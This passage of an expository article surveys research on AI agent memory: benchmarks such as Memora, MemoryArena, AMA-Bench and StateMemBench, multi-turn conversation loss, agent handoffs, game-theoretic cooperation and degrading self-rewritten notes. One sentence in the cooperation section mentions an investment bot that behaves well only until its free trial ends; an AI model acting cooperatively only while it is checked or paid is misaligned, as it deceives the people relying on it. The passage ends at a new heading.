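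Patel compared this to a saxophone lesson in which each student plays until the first mistake and then leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play well from the notes alone. Better notes would help a little, but much of what a player learns by practising is hard to put into words. In software, where more knowledge can be written down, Patel saw Claude Code undo an optimisation after a compaction because the summary left out the reason for it.

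The opposing view is that systems can learn well enough inside a long context, and that better models need less job-specific experience. Some of the evidence supports this. On Continual Learning Bench, simply keeping everything worked better than most of the designs meant to improve on it. Epoch AI found that newer models outscored older ones in its first board-game tests because they played better from the start. *EdgeBench* (2026), which tested agents on 134 tasks that each allow at least 12 hours of continuous work with feedback, found that the speed of learning within a single task roughly doubled every three months across model generations.

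If each task takes 50,000 tokens, even a million-token context window fills up after 20 tasks, and an employee may do thousands. The harness must then compact the history or move it to an external store, and the notepad results suggest that models can lose a good deal when this happens. Researchers could also put experience into a model's weights, which would be closer to what Patel has in mind, but Asawa and colleagues have not yet tested such a system.

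How much a stronger model helps depends on what the job requires people to learn. It can work out better tactics from a game's rulebook, so it may need less practice. But better reasoning would not let it know that a transmitter has gone silent, or that a customer made an agreement by phone last spring. If most of what experienced workers know consists of facts like these, better base models will not be enough without a system that records the facts and retrieves them when they matter.

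In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel announced a change of mind about the pace of AI, now expecting it to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. This progress is strong evidence about reasoning but weaker evidence about learning on the job, because a mathematician can usually state an open problem in full to someone who has never worked on it. The gains from practice in the board game are more modest but more relevant to the original objection.

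## Working with people and with other agents

Much of an experienced worker's knowledge is about particular people, such as what a client likes, what a colleague decided last month, and who has kept their word. An assistant that resets between conversations loses this knowledge. A model can also lose track of what the user wants within one conversation, even though every message is still in its context window. In that case, a reset may help. When several agents share a job, one may act on information that another has since replaced. An agent also needs to remember how others treated it to respond in kind.

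### Knowledge of a person

*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, a benchmark of simulated conversations between an assistant and ten invented professionals, whose preferences, activities and goals change over a week, a month or a quarter. In the quarter-long version, each person has an average of 1,991 conversations and adds, changes or withdraws a piece of information roughly 1,170 times.

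Remembering questions ask for stored facts, such as a to-do list. Reasoning questions require the assistant to combine several facts. For example, if a user with a weekly grocery budget of $100 mentions spending $45.50 in one conversation and $30.25 in another, the assistant should work out that $24.25 remains. Recommending questions ask for suggestions that fit the person's current tastes, so someone who has grown tired of Christopher Nolan's films should not get another one.

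Questions in older tests depend on far fewer earlier conversations. Uddin and colleagues found that 85% of the questions in LongMemEval, a 2024 benchmark, depend on no more than two. A question in the quarter-long Memora depends on 28 on average.

Memora also penalises answers that use outdated facts. The score for each question is

score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

where P is the share of the required current facts that the answer includes, F is the share of the outdated facts that it leaves out, and λ is the share of the question's criteria that concern outdated facts. Suppose a question has four current facts and two outdated ones, and the answer includes three of the current facts and one of the outdated ones. Then P = 0.75, F = 0.5 and λ = 2/6, so the score is 0.75 − 0.17 = 0.58.

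The table gives scores out of 100 for week-long and quarter-long histories.

| System | Remembering, week | Remembering, quarter | Recommending, week | Recommending, quarter | Reasoning, week | Reasoning, quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.3 | 23.4 | 54.8 | 53.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 26.6 | 19.1 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| A-Mem | 71.8 | 40.8 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
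| LangMem | 71.2 | 39.1 | 48.9 | 33.9 | 30.0 | 11.0 |
| MemoBase | 43.6 | 15.2 | 68.9 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 1.0 |

The first two systems are language models that read as much of the history as their context windows allowed. The other three are memory systems, which store facts as the conversations go on and retrieve some of them for each question. All three used GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, to write the answers. Even so, A-Mem scored nearly three times as high as GPT-5.2 on remembering a week, so the external store helped with recall. It helped much less with reasoning, where one missing expense makes the total wrong.

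Uddin and colleagues did not run a stateless baseline, but the scoring rule suggests roughly what one would score. An assistant with no history can't list a user's errands, so P would be close to 0. It would also avoid every outdated fact, but that alone earns no credit. Nearly the whole score on remembering questions is therefore state gain. Recommending is different because many suggestions would suit many people. GPT-5.2's recommending score hardly fell between a week and a quarter, although much less of the quarter's history could fit in its window. Uddin and colleagues think the models inferred likely preferences from whatever clues remained. A model with no history might also score well above zero, so a recommending score of 50 doesn't mean that memory contributed 50 points.

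Memory can also cause mistakes that an assistant without memory would not make. In one case, an assistant recommended a historical biography to a user who had switched from non-fiction to contemporary fiction. Of 25 recommendation errors examined, 16 came from outdated preferences. Summed over the three kinds of question, the average penalty for outdated facts in the memory systems rose from 18.2 points with a week of history to 29.5 with a quarter. For language models without extended reasoning, it fell from 32.6 to 17.8, because more of the old history no longer fitted in the context window and so the models could not repeat it.

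Memora's users are simulated, so it doesn't measure how forgetting affects real people. When an assistant forgets a project's background, the user can type it in again, and the answer may then be as good as before, but the user has lost time. At 40 words a minute, retyping a 200-word briefing takes five minutes, or 20 hours if done once a day for 240 working days. Pasting in a saved briefing would avoid most of this, but only for facts the user knows the assistant needs. An experiment with people would therefore have to record time and satisfaction as well as the quality of the work.

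### A request that arrives in pieces

Users often start with a vague request and add details as they go. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how this affects a model's answers. They took 600 complete requests from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. One request asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is 5 hours. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then supplies one fact per turn. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting may say 3 hours.

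In this test, the model receives a request in pieces over several messages. The harness deletes nothing, so the model can read every earlier message when it gives its last answer. Even so, the scores of 15 models were on average 39% lower than when they received the complete request at once. When a single message listed all the pieces, the models kept 95% of their original score, so rewording explains little of the loss. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test.

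| Task | Complete request | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Write a database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Call software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Solve a maths problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Write a caption for a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarise documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to separate ability from luck. They define aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score on a request, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the request lowered aptitude by 16% but raised unreliability by 112%. The models could usually still do the task, but their scores varied widely between runs.

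The main cause seems to be answering too early. A model fills in missing details with guesses, proposes a full solution, and then relies on it when new facts arrive. Its answers grow longer as it patches them. It also gives too much weight to the first and last messages and neglects those in between. Two GPT-4o models lost almost nothing on a translation task, where each new piece only adds sentences to translate.

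The scoring probably understates the problem. Laban and colleagues explain in the ICLR 2026 version that each conversation receives the score of its best attempt, so the model has several chances when the request is split but only one when it is complete.

### Why a fresh conversation helps

Repeating the facts is an obvious remedy, and Laban and colleagues tried it in several ways on four of the tasks.

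| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The complete request | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message, in a new conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, each time repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a final message restating them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Restating all the facts at the end of the conversation recovered about half the loss, 44% for the smaller model and 52% for the larger. Giving the same facts in a new conversation recovered 93% and 94%. In both cases the last message contains everything the model needs, so the remaining difference of 14 to 18 points comes from the old conversation. Clearing that conversation removes the model's early guesses, and the restated request carries over the facts the model needs.

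Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then start a new chat with the result. This is a little riskier than the experiment, in which the researchers' lists were complete. A model that has lost track of the request may omit a requirement or include one of its own guesses, so the user should check the summary before using it.

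### What newer models do

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the accuracy loss had shrunk only from 39% to 33%. The largest improvement was in Python, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reported results for five models on the same six kinds of task. When the request arrived in pieces, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o. Grok scored highest on complete requests but did not have the smallest drop.

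Looking facts up doesn't solve the problem either. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) gave ten models a search system and split 750 questions, each requiring several linked facts, across several messages. Answer quality fell by an average of 11.7% when the system searched with all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest one. The difference gives some indication of how much the search system gains by remembering the conversation. But with BM25, a simple keyword search, quality fell less when it used only the latest message than when it used them all, perhaps because long queries matched too many irrelevant documents.

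Two other tests suggest that long conversations remain difficult, though they don't isolate the cause. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) tests models on Chinese dialogues in which they must, for example, wait to act until the user's conditions are met. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 did best, but few answers met every requirement, and models tended to favour recent information over older instructions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 by the second follow-up. The follow-up questions may simply be harder, and the test has no version that presents everything at once for comparison.

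Training can recover much of the performance small models lose when a problem arrives in pieces. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first taught models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to ask for missing details instead of guessing. They then ran each model on two versions of the same problem, one with all the facts in a single message and one with the facts spread over several turns, and trained it to answer the second version as it already answered the first. On maths problems delivered in pieces, the models reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message scores. No stronger model supplied the answers, so the models must already have had the ability to solve the problems.

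In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) reset models after every turn. At each turn, the model saw only the question, the newest fact and a memory of at most 256 tokens, which it then rewrote. Training rewarded only a correct final answer. It raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy with this memory from 37% to 88% on school maths problems. Models trained this way also beat models trained on full histories by 15 to 36 points, even when both could see the whole history in the test. Having to decide what to keep apparently taught them to combine facts as they arrived. However, using the memory was easier than it would be in most conversations, because the question was repeated at every turn.

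### Which parts of a conversation to keep

If a model's own early replies mislead it, a harness could delete those replies and keep the user's messages. Li and colleagues tested this on 2,973 finished conversations. They replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027, but scores on tool calls rose by 0.223 and scores on code fell by 0.133. An early tool call based on a guess is easy to replace, while an early draft of a function may contain work that belongs in the final version.

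On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes after the deletion, and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since a model can give a different answer when rerun.

The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, removing at least one reply improved the score. But most individual removals did not change the score, and about 11% lowered it. The replies whose removal helped were not consistently the oldest or the newest, so a simple rule such as "keep the last three" would not reliably remove them.

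Real conversations depend less on their history than these tests do. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied logs of people's chats and judged that 36% of the later messages could be answered without any earlier text. They had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer with different parts of the history, and used GPT-5 to compare the answers. Giving the models the user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply often worked as well as giving them the full history, or better. The last exchange alone was often enough too. Removing all the history made the answers substantially worse, because many messages refer to earlier parts of the conversation.

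Keeping an old reply in view can do harm. In one example, a user asked for code that grouped data with a method called UMAP, then later asked for t-SNE instead. The model copied a setting from the old code that didn't belong in the new version, which introduced a bug. It wrote a correct program when the old code was removed.

### Handing work to another agent

When one agent passes a job to another, the second starts without the first one's context, much like a new session picking up a coding project. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a bug in which the software added the user's message to the history only after the handover, so the receiving agent got no task.

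In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a classification of 14 ways in which teams of language model agents fail. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), it draws on more than 1,600 annotated runs of seven popular systems. One of the failures is lost conversation history, in which an agent's context is cut unexpectedly and the agent goes back to an earlier state of the work. *Token Coherence* (2026) gives its rate as 2.8%. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives the same figure, and 2.2% for conversations that an agent restarts inappropriately. It presents both as rates in its own agents' runs, but they probably come from MAST, since they closely match the published MAST figures.

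*Token Coherence* describes the 2.8% as a share of all runs, but it is more likely a share of recorded failures, because the percentages for the different kinds of failure add up to 100. On that reading, lost history and restarts together make up 5% of failures.

That is a small share, but other categories may also involve lost state. Repeating finished steps accounts for 15.7% of failures, and ignoring what another agent said accounts for 1.9%. An agent may repeat a step because the record is gone or because it fails to use a record it can still see, and the categories don't separate these causes.

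*Token Coherence* reports that whenever one agent changes a shared document, the usual software tries to keep agents in agreement by putting the whole new version into the next prompt of every agent that might need it. With five agents, a 20,000-token document and 40 changes, that adds up to 4 million tokens.

Even up-to-date information may not be enough. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans a shipment from version 3 of a customer's requirements. The customer then cancels, which creates version 4. A second agent retrieves the latest requirements and the latest plan, and ships the order anyway because nobody has replaced the plan.

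Their remedy compares three versions of each requirement:

- F, the version the plan was based on
- C, the version the acting agent holds
- H, the current version held by whoever is responsible for it

An ordinary freshness check only tests whether C = H. In the example both are version 4, so the order passes. The system, called PlanFence, also requires F = H. If the versions differ, it fetches the current one, requests a new plan and checks again. If they still differ, it blocks the action.

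The researchers tested this in 30 workflows run by teams of five Qwen agents, changing one requirement after planning. With only the freshness check, the acting agent followed the outdated plan all 30 times. With PlanFence, all 30 workflows finished correctly. The change always came at a point where a freshness check would miss it, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such changes happen in practice. PlanFence also needs the application to record which versions each plan used. This adds little state, but the second agent can't reconstruct it from the plan alone.

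### Why cooperation needs memory

Agents that work for different people may have conflicting interests. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of this. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and each receives these points:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so two self-interested players get 1 each when they could have had 3. Repetition can change this. Suppose that after each round there is a 90% chance of another, which makes the average game ten rounds long. Suppose also that the partner plays tit for tat, meaning that it cooperates in the first round and then copies the player's last move. The player can expect

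always cooperating: 3 × 10 = 30

always defecting: 5 + 1 × 9 = 14

Alternating between defecting and cooperating, starting with a defection, earns about 26. Cooperating is best because the partner rewards it in the next round and punishes defection.

If the partner is reset after every round, it may still cooperate with some fixed probability q, but it can't base its choice on what the player did. In each round, the player then expects 3q from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + q whatever q is, and the player's choice doesn't affect later rounds. So the player defects, and the partner's best response is to defect too. Each expects 10 points, 20 fewer than when the partner could remember one bit, the player's last move.

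Both players need this memory. If only one remembers, the forgetful player can't punish it for defecting, so the player that remembers has no reason to cooperate. A note of the last move would be enough to restore cooperation, provided the forgetful player reads it. An agent with many partners also has to know which partner each note is about, because a record of a defection is useless or harmful if the agent matches it to the wrong one.

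Longer memory can reduce cooperation. Imagine two players who cooperate until they see a single defection and then defect forever. If each move comes out wrong by accident 1% of the time, the chance that 50 rounds pass without an accident is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. In the other 63% of games, cooperation ends permanently. Two tit-for-tat players do better because they remember and copy only the other's last move, so a second accident can restore cooperation. Over a very long game, they average 2.25 points a round, compared with about 1 for the players who never forgive.

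A player can also forgive accidental defections without losing its memory. One that retaliates only after two defections in a row would ignore nearly all accidents, but it needs to remember two moves. A partner who works out this rule can exploit it by defecting every other round.

Remembering how many rounds have been played can also do harm. If both players know that the game ends after round ten, neither has a reason to cooperate then, because no punishment can follow. The same reasoning then applies to round nine, and so on back to the start. Players who can't count the rounds don't know when the last one has arrived, so the threat of punishment still works. The investment bot that behaves well only until its free trial ends is a version of the same problem.

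These calculations assume players who use their memory as well as possible, and language models may not. Search agents with a history full of failed searches tended to give up, and a model that sees a long run of defections might likewise keep defecting after its partner offers to cooperate. Testing this would require varying how many past rounds the model sees while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The bargaining dialogues in which Qwen3.8-Flash did slightly better with its old reasoning didn't test this, because they varied the model's memory of its own reasoning, not of its partner's moves.

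## How much external memory restores

Most of the information that a reset removes could go into a file first. If a later session reads the right part of that file at the right moment, it should do about as well as a session that never lost anything. A simple ratio measures how close a memory system comes to this:

share restored = (score with the store − score with no memory) / (score with the full history − score with no memory)

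A share of 100% means the store is as useful as having the whole history in the context window. The share can exceed 100% because models often use a long history poorly.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash with no memory, with its full history and with several memory systems. They used LongMemEval, LoCoMo (questions about long personal conversations) and their own StateMemBench, in which facts change over time. The table gives the scores and the share restored, calculated from them.

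| What the model could use | LongMemEval | Restored | LoCoMo | Restored | StateMemBench | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.056 | 0% | 0.005 | 0% | 0.003 | 0% |
| Full history | 0.666 | 100% | 0.587 | 100% | 0.149 | 100% |
| Mem0 | 0.594 | 88% | 0.462 | 79% | 0.177 | 119% |
| A-Mem | 0.510 | 74% | 0.279 | 47% | 0.199 | 134% |
| LightMem | 0.056 | 0% | 0.020 | 3% | 0.012 | 6% |
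| StateMem (Fan and colleagues' own system) | 0.656 | 98% | 0.592 | 101% | 0.363 | 247% |

A good external memory store recovers most of the performance lost on questions about past conversations. The percentages on StateMemBench are high mainly because the model did so badly when given its full history.

LightMem restored almost nothing here. But in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured its accuracy on LoCoMo at 62.0%, just above the 61.5% they got from the full history. They used a different model, but the large gap between the two LightMem results suggests that how researchers set up a system can matter more than its design, so no single ranking of memory systems deserves much trust.

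### Where information gets lost

External memory restores a fact only if the system records it, keeps it intact and retrieves it when it is relevant, and the model then uses it. Suppose a customer says that deliveries should go to a new warehouse. The system may note that the customer discussed deliveries but leave out the address. It may save the address and later merge it with the old one. A search for "shipping label" may miss the entry. Or the system may retrieve both addresses, and the model may use the wrong one. If each of the four steps works 90% of the time and failures are independent, the model uses the new address only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

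Memory systems differ most in how they write to memory. Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Memory*, compared ten of them. The simplest systems split the history into chunks and index them without a language model. Mem0 has a model rewrite each exchange as short facts and decide whether each fact adds to, updates or deletes an existing entry. In Letta, the model decides when to write and search.

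Mem0's standard prompt targets facts about a person, so Omri and colleagues had to change it for classification tasks that depended on exact numerical labels. They also had to limit Letta's memory calls, because small models could make hundreds of duplicate calls. A new session can also start before the system has finished writing up the last one, in which case it must either wait or read an out-of-date store.

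In *AMA-Bench*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguished what a memory system loses when it writes notes from what it loses when it retrieves them. They asked a model questions about an agent's record in BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms, where they knew which steps contained each answer. The model received either those original steps, the memory system's notes on the same steps, or whatever the complete system retrieved. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly.

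| System | Original steps | The system's notes on those steps | What the system retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Mem1 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| A-Mem | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| MemoryBank | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Nearly all of MemoryBank's loss occurred when it wrote its notes, while HippoRAG2 wrote better notes but often failed to retrieve them. Even when given the right steps, the model answered fewer than half the questions correctly, so a perfect memory store would still have left most of the errors.

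Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check whether each memory store still contained the answers to 60 questions about agents' records. HippoRAG's store contained 10% of the answers, SimpleMem's 35%, AMA-Agent's 83% and PlugMem's 98%. HippoRAG saves relations between named things, so its store doesn't record details such as how many times an agent scrolled before leaving a page. PlugMem keeps the raw record, but its search usually returns a short note without the detail needed. Although its store held almost every answer, PlugMem scored 16.7% on questions about web browsing, compared with 43.9% for the full history.

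The model can also fail to use what the search finds. Fan and colleagues used a version of LongMemEval that supplies every fact needed for each answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still failed 36 of 306 questions, and AI judges attributed 16 of those failures to an outdated or incomplete version of the facts. People who checked the judges' labels blamed outdated facts less often, so 16 is probably an upper bound. The memory agent that sends reminders to a working agent is an attempt to fix this last step.

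### Remembering what an agent did

A summary can safely drop much of a conversation because a lot of it is filler. An agent's record is denser, with identifiers, error codes and page contents that a later step may need exactly.

AMA-Bench tests memory for such records with 2,496 questions about agents that browse the web, query databases, fix code, play games and act in simulated homes. A question may ask for a value at a particular step, or what had to be true before an action could work. The records average 57,000 tokens.

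With Qwen3-32B as the base model, access to the full record gave a score of 0.518. Thirteen existing systems scored lower, from 0.123 for Mem1 to 0.461 for MemoRAG. The conference poster by Zhao and colleagues shows only four of them, with scores between 0.340 and 0.461, which makes the systems look better than the full set does. A model that had seen none of the record would presumably score near zero. In that case, MemoRAG restored at most 89% of the loss and Mem1 at most 24%.

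Zhao and colleagues' own system, AMA-Agent, scored 0.572. It works as follows:

1. It reads each pair of neighbouring steps and saves what changed and which action caused the change, as a graph of linked entries.
2. When a question arrives, it retrieves the five entries most similar to it.
3. It judges whether they contain enough to answer.
4. If not, it follows links through the graph or searches the record by keyword, sometimes with scripts that it writes for the purpose.

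Replacing the graph with an ordinary search index lowered the score to 0.43, and removing the extra searches lowered it to 0.44. AMA-Agent also remained accurate on artificial records of 128,000 tokens, while the model given the full record became much less accurate beyond 32,000 tokens.

AMA-Agent's lead over the full record is less secure. The scores come from a Qwen3-32B judge. On F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, the full record scored higher (0.355 vs. 0.299). When Chen and colleagues tested AMA-Agent on three of the benchmark's six domains with the same base model, it scored 12 to 17 points below the full record in all three.

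Increasing model size from 8 to 32 billion parameters raised scores by only 0.038 on average, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the design of the memory matters more than the size of the model. But the same increase added 0.107 when the model could read the full record, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.723 that way. A capable enough model with a long enough context window may therefore do better with no memory system at all. In Continual Learning Bench, providing the full history also beat most dedicated memory systems.

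### Plain files and prebuilt indexes

One alternative is to keep the record as plain text and let the model search it. Chen and colleagues tested this with DCI-Lite, a harness that lets a model search text files for matching lines and then open the relevant parts. They compared it with the full history and seven memory systems on twelve sets of questions and tasks. The table shows some of the results. Scores are percentages, and a lower average rank is better.

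| Method | Agent records, household | Agent records, web | Agent records, databases | HotpotQA | LoCoMo | Average rank, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain files (DCI-Lite) | 32.2 | 37.2 | 25.5 | 87.5 | 45.0 | 3.67 |
| Full history | 26.9 | 43.9 | 35.4 | 58.0 | 61.5 | 4.00 |
| HippoRAG | 10.9 | 28.6 | 23.0 | 83.5 | 58.0 | 4.17 |
| LightMem | 9.4 | 25.3 | 15.6 | 78.5 | 62.0 | 5.11 |
| Mem-T | 26.0 | 32.1 | 10.0 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 6.06 |
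| AMA-Agent | 10.0 | 31.0 | 22.9 | 78.0 | 54.5 | 6.61 |

Plain files ranked best overall by a small margin, but giving the model the full history worked better on several tests. Files had a clear advantage on HotpotQA, where the 9,811 passages could not all fit in the context window. LoCoMo's conversations take only about 26,000 tokens, so the model could read them in full.

An index organises information before anyone knows what the questions will be, so it can leave out something that turns out to matter. A model searching plain files sees the question first and can try another word if its search returns too little. However, the files in this experiment held the whole record, so the result is evidence about searching, not about whether agents take good notes. Coding agents' progress files are a harder case, because the agent has to choose what goes into them.

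Indexes are worth building when an answer has to combine scattered statements. Chen and colleagues counted the questions that no single passage could answer. These made up 61% of questions on LoCoMo, where the indexed systems beat plain files by 13 to 14 points on average, but only 18% on HotpotQA, where the indexed systems lost by 13 to 15 points. Building an index also uses tokens, and HippoRAG used fewer in total than plain files only after about 32 questions about the same record.

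Chen and colleagues' AutoMEM combines the two approaches. The model can search the raw text or query an index, then checks whether it has found enough. This raised the plain-file score on LoCoMo from 45.0% to 67.3% and gave the best average rank, 3.10, but AutoMEM needs at least three or four model calls per question.

### Facts that change

A memory store can mislead an agent if it contains statements that were true when stored but no longer are. StateMemBench tests this with 234 simulated conversations about research projects, shopping and personal finance. For example, a team may decide how many outside annotators to hire based on how much material it has. If the amount changes later, the agent should recalculate the number of annotators.

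Most of these conversations contain about 3,000 tokens, which any current model can read at once, yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered only 14.9% of the questions correctly with the full text in its context. In 64% of cases it gave the wrong answer that the researchers had designed to be tempting, often an outdated value.

StateMem stores each fact as a separate record with its source and links to the facts it depends on. When a fact changes, the system marks the old record as superseded and hides it from the model. An ordinary program then follows the links and flags anything that may need recalculating. This raised accuracy to 36.3%, compared with 20.5% for the best alternative, which searched by similarity of meaning.

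Most of the improvement came from marking old facts as superseded. Storing separate facts scored 17.4% without this step and 29.8% with it. Following the links between facts did not help overall, since the system scored 37.3% without it. With a smaller Qwen model, StateMem scored 23.3% and a general-purpose graph system scored 22.4%, too small a difference to show which is better.

Fan and colleagues designed both the traps and the system that avoids them, and they treat the margins as an upper bound. A simpler test offers some reassurance. They gave a model the conversation and the retrieved text and, before it answered, had it list how each relevant value had changed. This improved six existing systems by 32 to 67 points on samples of 60 questions. A control prompt with the same text and a similar amount of writing accounted for part of the gain, but listing the changes added another 15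 to 32 points.

### Good recall, poor performance

People usually want an agent to act on what it remembers. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemoryArena, a set of 701 tasks whose later parts depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent may buy a camera in one session and a lens that fits it in the next. In the travel tasks, one traveller has a fixed plan, and five to eight others join with requests such as having dinner with a particular person on the second day.

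He et al. say that current memory systems score close to the maximum on tests such as LoCoMo, but these systems do badly on MemoryArena. The table shows results for a small GPT-5 model with different kinds of memory. For shopping and travel, it reports partial credit because the agent almost never completed a whole task.

| Memory | Shopping, steps completed | Travel, constraints met | Web search, solved | Maths, solved | Physics, solved | Seconds per step |
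|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 58% | 52% | 6% | 21% | 50% | 74 |
| Keyword search | 56% | 45% | 28% | 18% | 40% | 107 |
| Search by meaning | 55% | 50% | 23% | 25% | 50% | 107 |
| Letta | 50% | 35% | 16% | 11% | 45% | 133 |
| Mem0 | 45% | 24% | 24% | 18% | 25% | 115 |

External memory helped a great deal in web search, where a single step could produce more than 120,000 tokens of history. In shopping and travel, the memory systems that rewrite the history into short facts did worst, probably because the agent needed exact product details and time slots. He et al. also report gains in maths and physics, but the scores hardly support this, because the tests had only 40 maths and 20 physics problems and several memory systems did worse than the full history.

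Better memory alone would probably not have solved these tasks. During peer review, He and colleagues gave the agent the correct results of earlier steps. According to the conference's decision, this ruled out accumulating errors as the main cause of failure. A planner may also remember all 30 linked bookings and still be unable to fit them together. In *Harness the Memory* (2026), a smaller Qwen model met only 2.6% to 4.0% of the travel constraints whatever memory it used.

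Results from ALFWorld, the simulated house, also depend on which model uses the memory. GPT-5-mini solved 39 of 50 new tasks with no memory and 47 to 49 with a store of earlier attempts. The rule for deleting entries from a full store made no clear difference until three quarters of the new entries were irrelevant. The share of useful entries among the top five results then fell from 15.8% to 3.8% if the store kept the newest 50 entries, but hardly changed if it scored entries for usefulness and deleted the worst.

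Chen and colleagues found no such benefit with the older and smaller Qwen2.5-7B. It solved 46.7% of tasks without memory and at most 43.3% with any of the memory systems. Its notes described particular attempts and gave little general advice. Success rose to 71.7% when the researchers supplied a rule sheet distilled from expert play, so the model could follow good notes even though it could not write them.

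### Notes that get worse as the agent rewrites them

Many systems try to turn experience into general lessons by having a model rewrite its notes after each task to include what it learned. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that these notes often help at first and then become harmful.

The paper's clearest test used 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 could already solve all 19 without memory. It was then given the correct solutions to these same puzzles and wrote notes from them. When it wrote the notes in a single pass, it still solved every puzzle. When it updated them after each puzzle and kept going round the set, its accuracy fell to about 53% by the tenth round. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the drop came from rewriting the notes.

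Stronger models also seem to be affected. In another test, four models could freely inspect, revise and delete their notes as they worked through a long series of puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Two models ended with lower scores than they had without memory, one ended with the same score, and Claude Sonnet 5 still scored higher. Part of the decline from the peak is an artefact, because the highest point on a noisy curve is likely to be followed by a lower one. This artefact can't explain why two models finished below where they started, though a 10-point drop could be as few as five puzzles.

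The researchers then varied how GPT-5.4 could update its notes. Accuracy was 43.2% with ordinary rewriting and 64.0% when the model could add and delete entries but not edit them. It rose to 70.0% when the model could only add entries and could not see the old ones while writing. Keeping the original solutions instead of notes gave 76.6%.

Rewriting the notes does harm in several ways. The model may merge lessons from problems that only look alike. It may also drop the conditions under which a lesson applies, so that advice about putting objects away misleads it on a task where it has to clean them first. When the model practices repeatedly on one kind of puzzle, its notes can become so specific that they fail on slight variations. Prompt length alone did not cause the harm, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points.

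Rewriting can still help an agent remember facts. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent recalled 76% of the facts tested when it rewrote its text memory and 14% when it did not. Introducing errors into 40% of the details during rewriting lowered recall to 60%. A fact such as a birthday can stay the same through many accurate rewrites, but a lesson has to become more general each time without becoming wrong, which seems to be much harder.

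Zhang and colleagues accept that an agent's raw records eventually grow too large to keep in full, and that it will need some way to generalise from them. They recommend keeping the originals and writing separate lessons only when there is a good reason to.

### Copied mistakes

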